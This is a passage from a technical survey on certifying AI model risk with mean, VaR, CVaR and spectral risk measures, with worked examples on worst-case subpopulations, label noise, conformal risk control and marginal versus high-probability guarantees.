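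Developers often have no record of the sensitive feature. *Distributionally Robust Losses* notes, for example, that lenders in the United States generally may not ask loan applicants about race. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, argues that a risk measure can still make a model's performance more even across groups without that record. A bound on the CVaR of the loss itself also limits the average loss of every large enough group, but this CVaR includes the noise in individual losses.

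### Measuring the worst subpopulation of a real model

Attribute-defined CVaR is harder to compute, because each calibration case reveals one loss and not the average loss of everyone with the same attributes. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, solve this with a second model that predicts the loss from Z. They proceed as follows:

1. Split the data into several parts, set one aside, and train the second model on the others.
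2. In the part set aside, mark the share 1−β of cases with the highest predicted losses, and compute the CVaR of the predictions.
3. Add the average amount by which the marked cases' actual losses exceed the predicted ones.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

With the correction in step 3, the estimate is roughly the actual average loss of the cases for which the second model predicts the highest losses. This makes the method less sensitive to errors in the predicted losses. But the average loss of those cases can't exceed that of the true worst group of the same size defined by Z, so if the second model is poor at finding hard groups, the system will look safer than it is.

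Li and colleagues prove that the estimate has a valid confidence interval in large samples if the second model's errors shrink fast enough. Their finite-sample bounds contain an unspecified constant and grow in proportion to 1/(1−β), so small groups need much more data. A developer who wants a firm limit can certify the CVaR of the loss itself. By Jensen's inequality, this limit also covers every choice of Z, though it may be very loose.

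Li and colleagues first applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients by a factor of up to ten. The data covered 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the dose by trial and error. Earlier research found that, on average, a simple linear model predicted the dose at least as well as more complicated models. Li and colleagues tested whether this also held for the patients whose doses it predicted least accurately. They used every recorded feature as Z, including age, race and genetic markers, and compared two linear models with two based on decision trees.

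The linear models did about as well as the others for groups of every size down to 5%. Li and colleagues based that minimum on the rarest combination of race and an age of 50 or over. But for all four models, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Given only the average, it could have been up to 20 times as high. Errors varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either one separately, so breaking them down by only one at a time would have hidden much of the problem.

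If the relevant group size is unclear, one can fix the highest acceptable average loss and find the smallest group size at which the guarantee still holds. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. For system D, the worst group of mass m has an average loss of 0.2 + 0.008/m when m is between 1% and 16%. If a hospital accepts an average loss of up to 0.3, the smallest certified group for D is 8% of cases. For systems B and C it is 13.3%, and system A meets the target for groups of any size.

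### Choosing a model for satellite images

The second application tested whether the measure helps someone choose a model. Li and colleagues compared four neural networks that classify satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. They compared the networks on 11,483 validation images from 2003 to 2013, then tested the networks on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

Three of the networks were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. DenseNet ERM minimised the average loss, DenseNet IRM added a penalty meant to make it more reliable across settings, and DPN-68 had a different architecture. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The loss was cross-entropy, which has no upper limit and is high when a network gives the correct class a low probability.

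| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Average loss, later images | Average loss, later images from Africa | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

A developer choosing by average loss on the earlier images would have picked DenseNet IRM. The worst-subpopulation measure, calculated from the same images with groups defined by data such as location and weather, favoured CLIP WiSE-FT, and CLIP WiSE-FT's lead grew as the groups became smaller. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was slightly better overall and much better in Africa, where all the networks were least accurate.

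This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four networks, and Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust. The dual formula doesn't guarantee the result, because the later images need not be a reweighting of the earlier ones. The choice of Z also mattered, since the worst-case losses of all four networks rose considerably when they added the correct class to the attributes.

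### When the worst cases are labelling errors

A common objection to CVaR is that the cases with the highest losses may be mistakes in the data. Suppose a classifier is always right, but a random 2% of the calibration labels are wrong. Its measured error rate is 2%, and the 95% CVaR of the loss is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. The attribute version stays near 0.02, because random errors are spread evenly over the groups. It would also stay near 0.02 if the labels were right and the classifier failed at random on 2% of cases. Telling these two situations apart requires rechecking the labels.

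Mistakes in the calibration data mostly make a certificate looser. Suppose 1% of the calibration population is corrupted and the other 99% is representative. A group that makes up 5% of the representative cases makes up 4.95% of the whole population, so a CVaR bound at the 95.05% level limits its average loss, whatever the corrupted cases look like. This argument fails if the mistakes are concentrated among hard cases, because the remaining cases are too easy to be representative.

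The objection is more serious for training. Minimising CVaR is attractive to a developer who has no group labels, and Duchi and Namkoong show why with a model that predicts a single number. If 90% of the data is centred on 0 and 10% on 10, predicting 1 gives the lowest average squared error. As the share of worst cases in the CVaR shrinks towards zero, the best prediction moves to 5, halfway between the two groups, even though the training uses no group labels. But a cluster of false data at 10 would also move the prediction to 5.

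Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that this happens with real data. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. CVaR training gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst demographic group. They then removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training cases, 200 at a time, retraining after each round. On the remaining data, CVaR training became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, it deteriorated sharply again, while ordinary training was barely affected.

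Removing the hardest cases would make almost any training method look better, so the improvement alone doesn't prove those cases were mistakes. The flipped labels are stronger evidence because Zhai and colleagues knew which of them were wrong.

Their remedy is to discard the fraction ε of cases with the highest losses at each training step and take the CVaR of the rest. In the ten-image example with ε = 10%, this removes the image with loss 1. The worst 25% of the other nine is 2.25 images, so the CVaR falls from 0.70 to (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2)/2.25 = 0.42.

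The trimmed CVaR would not work as a certificate for rare severe failures, because trimming can remove those failures. Discarding 1% of system D's cases removes all of its total failures and lowers its 95% CVaR from 0.36 to 0.20. Discarding 4% of system B's cases makes it look perfect.

Zhai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst group's loss that allows for the discarded cases. The group's average loss is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and 3σ/m × √(ε/(1−ε)), where m is the mass of the smallest group and σ² is an upper bound on the average squared loss of the good data. With m = 5% and ε = 1%, the second quantity is about 6σ, so for losses between 0 and 1 the bound is informative only if σ is below about 0.17.

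Trimming helped in the experiments. The table gives worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, CelebA (celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour) and CivilComments (online comments sorted by toxicity).

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | Trimmed CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain on CelebA is clear, but on CivilComments the confidence intervals overlap. Zhai and colleagues also chose the ε that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Since ε = 0 gives ordinary CVaR, the trimmed version was unlikely to score worse.

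Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, suggest another reason why CVaR training disappoints. In their bird photographs, ordinary training did worst on waterbirds on land, which made up about 1.2% of the training data. The best CVaR setting focused on the worst 20% of cases, but waterbirds on land were only 1% to 10% of those cases, varying over the course of training. If the CVaR at that level is c, the bound on the group's average loss is 0.2c/0.012, or about 17c, so lowering the CVaR need not help the group at all.

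Their alternative is to train an ordinary model briefly, note which training examples it gets wrong, and then train a new model with those examples counted many times. Accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs was 72.6% with ordinary training, 75.9% with CVaR and 86.7% with this method. A method that used group labels throughout training reached 91.4%.

All of these results relied on some group labels, which Liu and colleagues used to choose each method's settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR training fell from 75.9% to 62.0%. Zhai and colleagues also had difficulty choosing a model without group labels. They tried choosing the one with the lowest CVaR or the lowest trimmed CVaR, found neither satisfactory, and left the problem open.

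## When do the three guarantees disagree, and which failure patterns does each rule out?

Systems A to D all have a mean loss of 0.04, so a mean certificate can't distinguish them. VaR and CVaR can, but they rank the systems in different orders.

| System | Mean loss | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR | Severe-failure rate (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.80 | 4% |
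| C | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1% |
| Order, best first | All tie | B, A, D, C | A, D, C, B | A and C tie, then D, B |

VaR ranks B first despite B's severe failures. CVaR ranks B last, but it also ranks D ahead of C, although D sometimes misses a whole polyp and C never does. D ranks higher because its five worst losses in every 100 images add up to 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, while C's add up to 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Someone who would still choose C over D disagrees with the loss scale or the CVaR level.

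Changing the level can reverse either order:

| Level | Order by VaR | Order by CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | B and C (0), A (0.04), D (0.2) | A (0.04), D (0.28), B and C (0.4) |
| 95% | B (0), A (0.04), D (0.2), C (0.5) | A (0.04), D (0.36), C (0.5), B (0.8) |
| 99% | A (0.04), D (0.2), C (0.5), B (1) | A (0.04), C (0.5), B and D (1) |

System D ranks last by 90% VaR and second by 99% VaR. By CVaR, C overtakes D at about the 97.3% level, where total failures raise D's average loss over its worst cases to 0.5. Only A's first place by CVaR holds at every level. CVaR is never below the mean, so no system with a mean loss of 0.04 can have a lower CVaR than A, which loses 0.04 in every case.

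### Converting one guarantee into another

A buyer may have a certificate for one measure and a question about another. For losses between 0 and B, these conversions hold:

- The mean and the VaR are both at most the CVaR, as noted earlier. The worst cases average at least as much as all cases, and none of them has a loss below the VaR.
- The CVaR is at most the mean divided by 1−β. The worst share contributes (1−β) × CVaR to the mean, and the other cases contribute at least 0.
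- If the VaR is at most q, the mean is at most βq + (1−β)B. At least a share β of cases have losses up to q, and the rest have losses up to B.
- If the VaR is at most q, the CVaR can still be as high as B, because every loss in the worst share could equal the cap.

With a mean of 0.04, the 95% CVaR must lie between 0.04 and 0.8. System A is at the bottom of this range and B is at the top. A system reaches the top exactly when at least a share β (here 95%) of its cases have no loss. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses this identity to study how CVaR behaves when failures are scarce. C falls short of the top because only 92% of its cases have no loss.

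The CVaR limit derived from a certified mean weakens quickly as the level rises, because the conversion multiplies the mean by 20 at the 95% level and by 100 at the 99% level. A certified mean of 0.04 therefore gives no information about CVaR at levels of 96% or more, where the converted limit is at least 1.

### When the loss is yes or no

Many AI losses have only two values. A classifier is right or wrong, and an agent either deletes the database or doesn't. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the mean loss is p, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove the relation mentioned earlier:

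CVaR = min(1, p/(1−β)).

If the share of cases that are failures, p, is less than 1−β, all the failures fall within the worst 1−β of cases and make up a fraction p/(1−β) of them. If p is at least 1−β, the worst 1−β of cases are all failures.

For a yes-or-no loss (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), certifying that the 95% CVaR is at most 0.36 is the same as certifying that the failure rate is at most 0.05 × 0.36 = 1.8%. More generally, for any c below 1, bounding the CVaR at level β by c is the same as bounding the mean by (1−β)c. A vendor who advertises a CVaR guarantee for such a loss is offering an ordinary error-rate guarantee, so the buyer should convert it to a failure rate before comparing it with others.

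The same thing happens in training. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls it "criterion collapse": the classifier with the lowest error rate p also has the lowest CVaR, the lowest quantile at every level and the lowest value of many other measures of tail risk. This is because the average of any fixed function f of the loss is f(0) + p(f(1) − f(0)), so minimising it means making p as small as possible or, if f(1) is below f(0), as large as possible. The converse doesn't always hold. Classifiers with error rates of 6% and 50% both have a 95% CVaR of 1, so someone choosing by CVaR alone could pick the worse one.

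Zhai and colleagues found an exception for randomized classifiers. Suppose five models are each right in 90% of cases, and in every case at least four of them are right. A system that picks one of the five at random for each case still has an error rate of 10%, but its chance of a wrong answer is never more than one in five. The 90% CVaR of its expected loss per case is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model.

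This CVaR averages over the random choice of model before selecting the worst cases. But each patient receives only one answer, which is right or wrong, and the CVaR computed from those answers is still 1. Randomising spreads the risk more evenly over patients, which may be fairer, but the number of wrong answers stays the same.

### What each guarantee rules out on its own

The three guarantees differ when losses can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a buyer can get a certificate that the mean loss is at most 0.04, that the 95% VaR is at most 0.2, or that the 95% CVaR is at most 0.36. System D has exactly these values, so it only just qualifies for each certificate. The table shows the worst that each certificate allows, and the last column applies to a system that has all three.

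| Worst case allowed | Mean ≤ 0.04 | 95% VaR ≤ 0.2 | 95% CVaR ≤ 0.36 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-failure rate (s = 0.9) | 4.4% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Average loss in a group of 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Average loss in a group of 3% | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss shared by every case | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The first row comes from the limits derived earlier: α/s = 0.04/0.9 for the mean, 1−β = 0.05 for VaR (because q is below s), and (1−β)c/s = 0.018/0.9 for CVaR.

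For a group that makes up a share m of cases, the earlier limit on average loss under the mean guarantee is α/m. Under the CVaR guarantee, it is c for groups of 5% or more and (1−β)c/m for smaller groups. Both limits are capped at 1. Under the VaR certificate, half of the 10% group could have a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0.2, for an average of 0.6. A 3% group could have an average loss of 1, because the VaR certificate doesn't limit losses in the worst 5% of cases.

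If every case has the same loss, the mean, VaR and CVaR all equal that loss, so each entry in the last row is the certified limit itself. The CVaR certificate is the strictest of the three about severe failures but the most lenient here.

Holding all three certificates usually gives the smallest of their three limits, but for the group of 10% it gives a lower limit than any of them. The worst 5% of all cases have an average loss of at most 0.36, and every other case has a loss of at most 0.2. The group's average loss is therefore at most (0.05 × 0.36 + 0.05 × 0.2)/0.1 = 0.28, which is exactly the average for D's worst 10% of cases.

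Each certificate also excludes a failure pattern that the other two accept:

| Failure pattern | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR | Excluded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every case | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Mean only |
| 0.3 in 10% of cases | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | VaR only |
| 1 in 3% of cases | 0.03 | 0 | 0.60 | CVaR only |
| 1 in 1.5% of cases | 0.015 | 0 | 0.30 | None |
| 1 in 6% of cases | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | All three |

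The fourth pattern is the most worrying because a system with it would pass all three tests, yet at ten million requests a day it would produce 150,000 total failures daily. System C never fails severely but would pass only the first test.

### Losses with no cap

If losses can be arbitrarily large, the severe-failure limits stay the same, since none depends on the cap. The VaR certificate no longer gives any group limits, because the 5% of cases above the quantile can have losses of any size. The mean certificate now gives the 3% group a limit of 1.33, and the CVaR limits don't change.

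The mean and CVaR certificates limit failure rates more tightly as failures get worse. For a disaster with a loss of 90, a hundred times the usual threshold, the mean certificate allows a rate of at most 0.044% and the CVaR certificate at most 0.02%, while the VaR certificate still allows 5%.

Such certificates are hard to obtain. A loss of a million in one case in a million adds 1 to the mean and 20 to the 95% CVaR, but 1,000 calibration cases would almost certainly not include it. Without a cap or some other assumption about the losses, the developer cannot rule out such a loss.

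Comparisons between models also become sensitive to single cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* gives a lower bound on the probability that replacing one case out of n changes which model has the lowest CVaR on the sample. For a constructed example in which the average of Lᵏ is finite, the bound is a constant times n^(1−k)/(log n)². If k = 1.5, a hundred times as much data reduces the factor n^(1−k) only tenfold.

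### One bound for the whole quantile curve

The method of Snell and colleagues, introduced earlier, certifies all three measures from a single curve below the true F. The developer constructs the curve as follows:

1. Sort the n calibration losses from lowest to highest.
2. For each position i, find a number bᵢ such that, with probability at least 1−δ, F at the i-th loss is at least bᵢ for all positions at once. These numbers depend only on n, δ and the chosen statistical test, and never on the losses themselves.
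3. Draw the lowest curve consistent with these limits. It stays at bᵢ from the i-th loss up to the next one, and reaches 1 only at the cap.

The curve gives valid limits for every measure and level at once, so an auditor can ask for 99% CVaR after the developer has reported 95% VaR. The developer can answer from the same curve without using any more of the error probability δ.

Suppose 1,000 calibration cases match system D exactly, with 10 losses of 1, 150 of 0.2 and 840 of 0. The simplest curve, from the DKW inequality, lies 3.9 percentage points below the observed distribution at 95% confidence. The table shows the bounds this curve gives for these cases and for 100,000 cases in the same proportions.

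| Measure | True value | Bound from 1,000 cases | Bound from 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| 95% VaR | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 95% CVaR | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The curve counts another 3.9% of cases as total failures, which adds only 0.039 to the mean. But together with the 1% in the sample, these cases make up almost all of the worst 5%, so the CVaR bound is close to 1.

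More careful statistics can tighten the bound a lot. If the developer had decided in advance to count losses above 0.2 and found 10 in 1,000, it could say with 95% confidence that the true share of such losses is at most about 1.7%. The CVaR would then be at most (0.017 × 1 + 0.033 × 0.2)/0.05, or about 0.47. The Berk–Jones curve provides some of this improvement at every position.

### Certified and actual losses on photographs

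Snell and colleagues ran the photograph experiments mentioned earlier on MS-COCO, a collection of images labeled with 80 kinds of object. The loss is 1 minus the average of the share of present objects that the system lists and the share of absent objects that it leaves out. Listing all 80 kinds or none of them gives a loss of 0.5. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 photographs to choose among 500 thresholds and tested the chosen threshold on another 1,500 photographs.

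The first experiment compared the Berk–Jones bounds for thresholds chosen in different ways, with VaR and CVaR at the 90% level.

| Threshold chosen for the lowest bound on | Mean bound | VaR bound | CVaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.088 | 0.203 | 0.472 |
| VaR | 0.101 | 0.179 | 0.460 |
| CVaR | 0.107 | 0.190 | 0.453 |

Each measure's bound is lowest when the developer chooses the threshold by that measure. Choosing by the mean raised the CVaR bound by only 4%, while choosing by CVaR raised the mean bound by 22%. The differences were larger on other data. For a model that labels emotions in Reddit comments, choosing by the mean instead of VaR raised the VaR bound from 0.230 to 0.503. For a model that classifies small images, choosing by CVaR raised the mean bound from 0.156 to 0.353.

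It would be wrong to conclude from the figure of 0.472 that the worst tenth of photographs had an average loss of nearly a half. A second experiment on the same photographs compared the certified bounds with the losses on the test images:

| Measure | How the bound was computed | Certified | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Betting bound | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Mean | Berk–Jones curve | 0.088 | 0.048 |
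| VaR | One sorted loss | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| VaR | Berk–Jones curve | 0.179 | 0.134 |
| VaR | Bound designed for the mean | 0.968 | 0.154 |
| CVaR | Berk–Jones curve, upper part only | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| CVaR | Berk–Jones curve | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| CVaR | Constant-width band | 0.971 | 0.228 |

The actual CVaR was about 0.21, more than four times the mean. The best certificate was twice the actual CVaR because it included a margin for bad luck in the calibration sample.

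Most of that margin comes from bad cases that the sample might have missed, which CVaR weights heavily. To cover 500 thresholds at 95% confidence, the method allows each one an error probability of 0.0001. It therefore can't rule out that 1.8% of all photographs have a loss of 1, because a sample of 500 would miss all of them with probability 0.982^500, or about 0.0001. Those photographs add 0.18 to a bound on the 90% CVaR, but only 0.018 to a bound on the mean. With the same error probability, the constant-width band is about 9.6 percentage points wide. It treats nearly all of the worst 10% as total failures, which explains the bound of 0.971.

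The fifth row shows how loose a VaR bound can be when it is converted from a bound on the mean. The VaR bound of 0.968 matches the method's mean bound of 0.097 divided by 0.1, which is the conversion at the 90% level. Sorting the losses and reading off a high one gave a bound of 0.166 from the same amount of data. Converting the true mean of 0.048 would still give a bound of only 0.48.

The CVaR on the test images never exceeded its bound in 1,000 trials, although 95% confidence allows it to do so in about 50. Better methods can make such bounds less conservative. Shi and colleagues also used MS-COCO, with 200 calibration photographs, a loss that counts only missed objects, and a target of 0.4 for the 80% CVaR. With Snell and colleagues' tail-focused bound, the actual CVaR was 0.325 below the target, and the system listed 6.8 objects per photograph. With Shi and colleagues' method, the average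 gap was 0.082, and the system listed 3.3 objects.

A system with a certified CVaR of 0.4 can have a safer tail than one certified at 0.3 if the first system's vendor used a looser method or fewer calibration cases. To compare the systems themselves, the buyer needs losses measured on the same test cases.

### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure, which is more flexible than CVaR, is a weighted average of the loss quantiles, with weights that never fall as the loss gets worse. The mean and CVaR are spectral, but VaR isn't, because it puts all the weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, with the mean counting as CVaR at level 0.

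Yeh and colleagues extended conformal risk control to CVaR in 2025 and left wider families of risk measures to future work. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the spectral family and tests it on image models. Its main example combines 95% of the mean with 5% of the 90% CVaR, which gives the best 90% of cases a weight of 0.95 and the worst 10% a weight of 1.45.

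This mixture is only slightly stricter about severe failures than the mean. A scores 0.04 on it, D scores 0.052, and B and C both score 0.058. A limit of 0.1 on the mixture allows severe failures in up to 0.1/(1.45 × 0.9) = 7.7% of cases. The same limit on the mean allows 11.1%, and on the 90% CVaR it allows 1.1%.

The method builds on *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025), which treats the unknown positions of the calibration losses in the full distribution as random. For each candidate setting λ, it works like this:

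1. Sort the n calibration losses and add the cap B at the end.
2. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them, which divides the interval into n+1 gaps.
3. Assign the lowest loss to the first gap, the next lowest to the second, and so on, and compute the spectral risk of the result.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times. Accept λ if the draws show with high confidence that the risk is at or below the target at least 95% of the time.

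Each gap has an average width of 1/(n+1), so for the mean, the average over many draws is the sum of the losses plus B, divided by n+1. Conformal risk control compares this same quantity with its target.

The proof of the guarantee covers an ideal version of step 2, in which the gaps come from the calibration losses' actual positions in the true distribution. A developer doesn't know those positions, so the working version uses uniform random numbers instead. Esfeh and colleagues treat the difference as a numerical approximation, but the theorem for the ideal version doesn't by itself establish a guarantee for the working version.

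On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the system lists the categories that might be correct for each photograph. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 0.1, conformal risk control listed 6.4 categories per photograph and included the correct one 92.7% of the time, while the mixture listed 11.2 and included it 94.9% of the time. At a target of 0.01, conformal risk control listed 84 categories. The mixture listed all 1,000, which ensures that the correct category is included but does nothing to narrow the choice.

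If the loss is 1 when the list omits the correct category and 0 otherwise, a mean certificate could have given the same guarantee. At miss rates up to 10%, the mixture is 1.45 times the miss rate, so a target of 0.1 requires a miss rate of at most 6.9%. With a different way of scoring categories, the method's lists included the correct category 93.7% of the time, close to the 93.1% minimum that this limit implies.

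The supplement to *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* also tests the 90% CVaR alone, on a CLIP model that the researchers hadn't trained on the categories. Averaged over targets of 0.1 and 0.05, the lists grew from 4.8 categories under standard calibration to 101 under CVaR calibration, and the miss rate fell from 7.2% to 0.5%. For a yes-or-no loss, limiting the 90% CVaR to 0.1 or 0.05 is equivalent to limiting the miss rate to 1% or 0.5%.

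Some of the CVaR figures in the supplement can't be right. For sketches of ImageNet categories, the supplement lists the 95% CVaR of this model's misses as 0.101 before adaptation with a method called Conf-OT and 0.004 after. But the adapted system missed the correct category 0.6% of the time, so its mean loss was 0.006, and CVaR can't be below the mean. The 95% CVaR of a yes-or-no loss with that mean is 0.12, slightly higher than before the adaptation.

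In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) use spectral measures to plan a vehicle's path around obstacles. The loss is the error in an obstacle's predicted position minus a safety buffer, which is set by calibration. They compare the 90% CVaR with the Wang measure, whose weight rises smoothly with the size of the loss. At the strength they chose, the weight is 0.3 at the median loss, 2.2 at the 90th percentile and about 11 at the 99th. In a test with stationary obstacles, CVaR led to a buffer of 2.25 metres and the Wang measure to 2.36 metres.

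One experiment used 1,000 simulations of a moving obstacle whose predicted positions were wrong by half a metre in each direction. An ordinary planner that treated the predictions as correct exceeded its risk limit at least once in 52.9% of runs and avoided the obstacle in 67.5%. The calibrated planner exceeded the limit in 6.0% of runs and always avoided the obstacle. Both planners used the 90% CVaR, so the improvement came from calibrating on real prediction errors rather than from the choice of risk measure. The proof assumes that the developer knows the loss distribution, but the experiment estimated it from 100 extra cases.

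## What is the probability in a guarantee taken over?

Two hospitals can calibrate the same polyp model with the same method and still deploy different systems, because their calibration images differ and produce different settings of λ. A guarantee therefore involves two sources of randomness: the sample of calibration data, which determines the system a hospital gets, and the sample of new cases, which determines how that system performs.

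### Marginal and high-probability guarantees

A marginal guarantee averages over the draws of both the calibration data and the new case. Conformal risk control, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, provides this kind of guarantee. A high-probability guarantee limits R, the deployed system's mean loss on new cases, except with a small probability δ over the draw of the calibration data. In symbols, the marginal guarantee is E[R] ≤ α and the high-probability guarantee is P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ.

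Suppose half of all calibration draws produce a system that never fails, and the other half produce one that fails totally in 10% of cases.

| | Mean loss | 90% CVaR | 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System from a lucky draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System from an unlucky draw | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two systems | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal value (cases from both systems pooled) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |

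The marginal 90% CVaR is 0.5 because 5% of the pooled cases are total failures, which make up half of the worst 10%. A developer could correctly certify that figure, yet half of the deployed systems have a CVaR of 1, the highest possible value.

A vendor who calibrates separately for 500 hospitals may reasonably care about the average over calibration draws, but a hospital that calibrates once will use only the system that its own draw produces. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* makes this point with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's remark that an astronaut leaving for Mars wants to know about this vehicle, not about the average of an imaginary population of similar ones.

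### What a marginal CVaR bound limits

In the table, the marginal CVaR equals the average CVaR of the two systems. In general it is at least that average, so a marginal CVaR bound also limits the average CVaR over calibration draws. To prove this, write D for the calibration data and fix any t. Then

t + E[(L−t)₊]/(1−β) = E_D[ t + E[(L−t)₊ | D]/(1−β) ] ≥ E_D[ CVaR_β(L | D) ].

The equality only splits the averaging into two stages, first over new cases for each system and then over draws of D. The inequality holds because, for each D, the expression in square brackets is the function that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimize to get CVaR, so it is never below that system's CVaR. When t minimizes the left side, the left side equals the marginal CVaR.

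The gap can be large. At the 95% level, the pooled cases in the example have a CVaR of 1, while the two systems' CVaRs still average 0.5.

If the marginal CVaR is at most c, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction c/x of draws can produce a system with a CVaR of x or more. With c = 0.36, up to 36% of draws could produce a system with a CVaR of 1, and up to 72% could produce one with a CVaR of at least 0.5.

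VaR has no such property. In the last column of the table, the marginal 95% VaR is 0 although the two systems average 0.5. A marginal VaR bound limits only the average share of cases with a loss above q.

### How often the deployed system exceeds its target

A tightly calibrated marginal method exceeds its target in nearly half of all calibration draws. For example, with a yes-or-no loss, 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 0.05, conformal risk control allows 49 failures. Suppose the true failure rate falls smoothly as λ rises and is exactly 5% at some setting. If 49 or fewer calibration cases fail at that setting, the method deploys a less cautious one, whose true failure rate is above 5%. The expected number of failures at the 5% setting is 50, so this happens in about 48% of draws. The excess is usually small, with only one draw in ten giving a failure rate above about 5.9%.

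*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* measured this in two experiments, each with 10,000 random draws. In an artificial task, the loss on a case was the share of four random numbers between 0 and 1 that exceeded λ, so the true expected loss was 1−λ. With ten calibration cases and a target of 0.4, conformal risk control deployed a system above the target in 20.9% of draws. This figure follows from the argument above. With so few cases, the added B lowers the permitted calibration average to 0.34, which allows at most 13 of the 40 random numbers to exceed λ. At λ = 0.6, where the expected loss equals the target, 13 or fewer exceed λ in about 21% of draws.

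The other experiment used 1,000 MS-COCO photographs for calibration and 3,952 for testing. The loss was the share of objects that the system failed to list.

| Method | Draws above the target | Objects listed per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.8% | 2.93 |
| Snell and Griffiths's method | 5.1% | 3.04 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.0% | 3.57 |

Snell and Griffiths's method applies the random-gap procedure described earlier to the mean loss, and accepts a setting if at least 95% of the simulated means are at or below the target. On the photographs, it was much more reliable, and the list was only 4% longer. With ten cases, it was far more conservative, and the average true loss fell from 0.336 to 0.176, less than half the target.

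None of these frequencies contradicts the guarantee of conformal risk control, whose average loss stayed below the target in the artificial task. They also don't show how far the bad draws exceeded the target.

### Methods with a high-probability guarantee

Risk-controlling prediction sets, an older method than conformal risk control, limit the mean loss of the deployed system as follows:

1. For each setting λ, compute an upper confidence bound on the mean loss, which is wrong with probability at most δ.
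2. Deploy the least cautious setting for which the bounds there and at every more cautious setting are at most α.

Checking hundreds of settings doesn't raise the error probability above δ. If the deployed setting is unsafe, the most cautious unsafe setting must also have had a bound below α, although its true mean loss is above α. The bound must therefore have failed at that one setting, which doesn't depend on the calibration data.

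This argument holds only if the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Learn then test, a related method, doesn't need that condition. It tests each setting separately and corrects for the number of tests. Yeh and colleagues note that this correction typically makes the bounds looser. With 100 settings and δ = 0.05, the simplest correction allows each test an error probability of 0.0005.

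*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) extended the method to CVaR and compared it with the marginal version on the 1,781 polyp images from the original conformal risk control experiment. Each of 1,000 trials used 200 images to choose t, 800 to calibrate and 781 to test. The target was a 90% CVaR of at most 0.2, with 80% confidence.

The marginal method met the target in 65% of trials and the high-probability method in 83%. The median marked region was 7.98 times the size of the polyp with the marginal method and 8.45 times with the high-probability method. Most of the excess area therefore came from the CVaR target itself rather than from the extra confidence.

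For very rare failures, the choice of δ matters as much as the limit. Suppose a developer wants a severe-failure rate of at most one in a million and accepts only settings with no severe failures in calibration. A setting with a rate exactly at the limit then passes n cases with probability 0.999999ⁿ, which gives these requirements:

| Guarantee | Calibration cases, none failing severely | Highest share of draws that exceed the limit |
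|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 999,999 | 37% |
| 95% confidence | 3.0 million | 5% |
| 99.9% confidence | 6.9 million | 0.1% |
| 99.9999% confidence | 13.8 million | 0.0001% |

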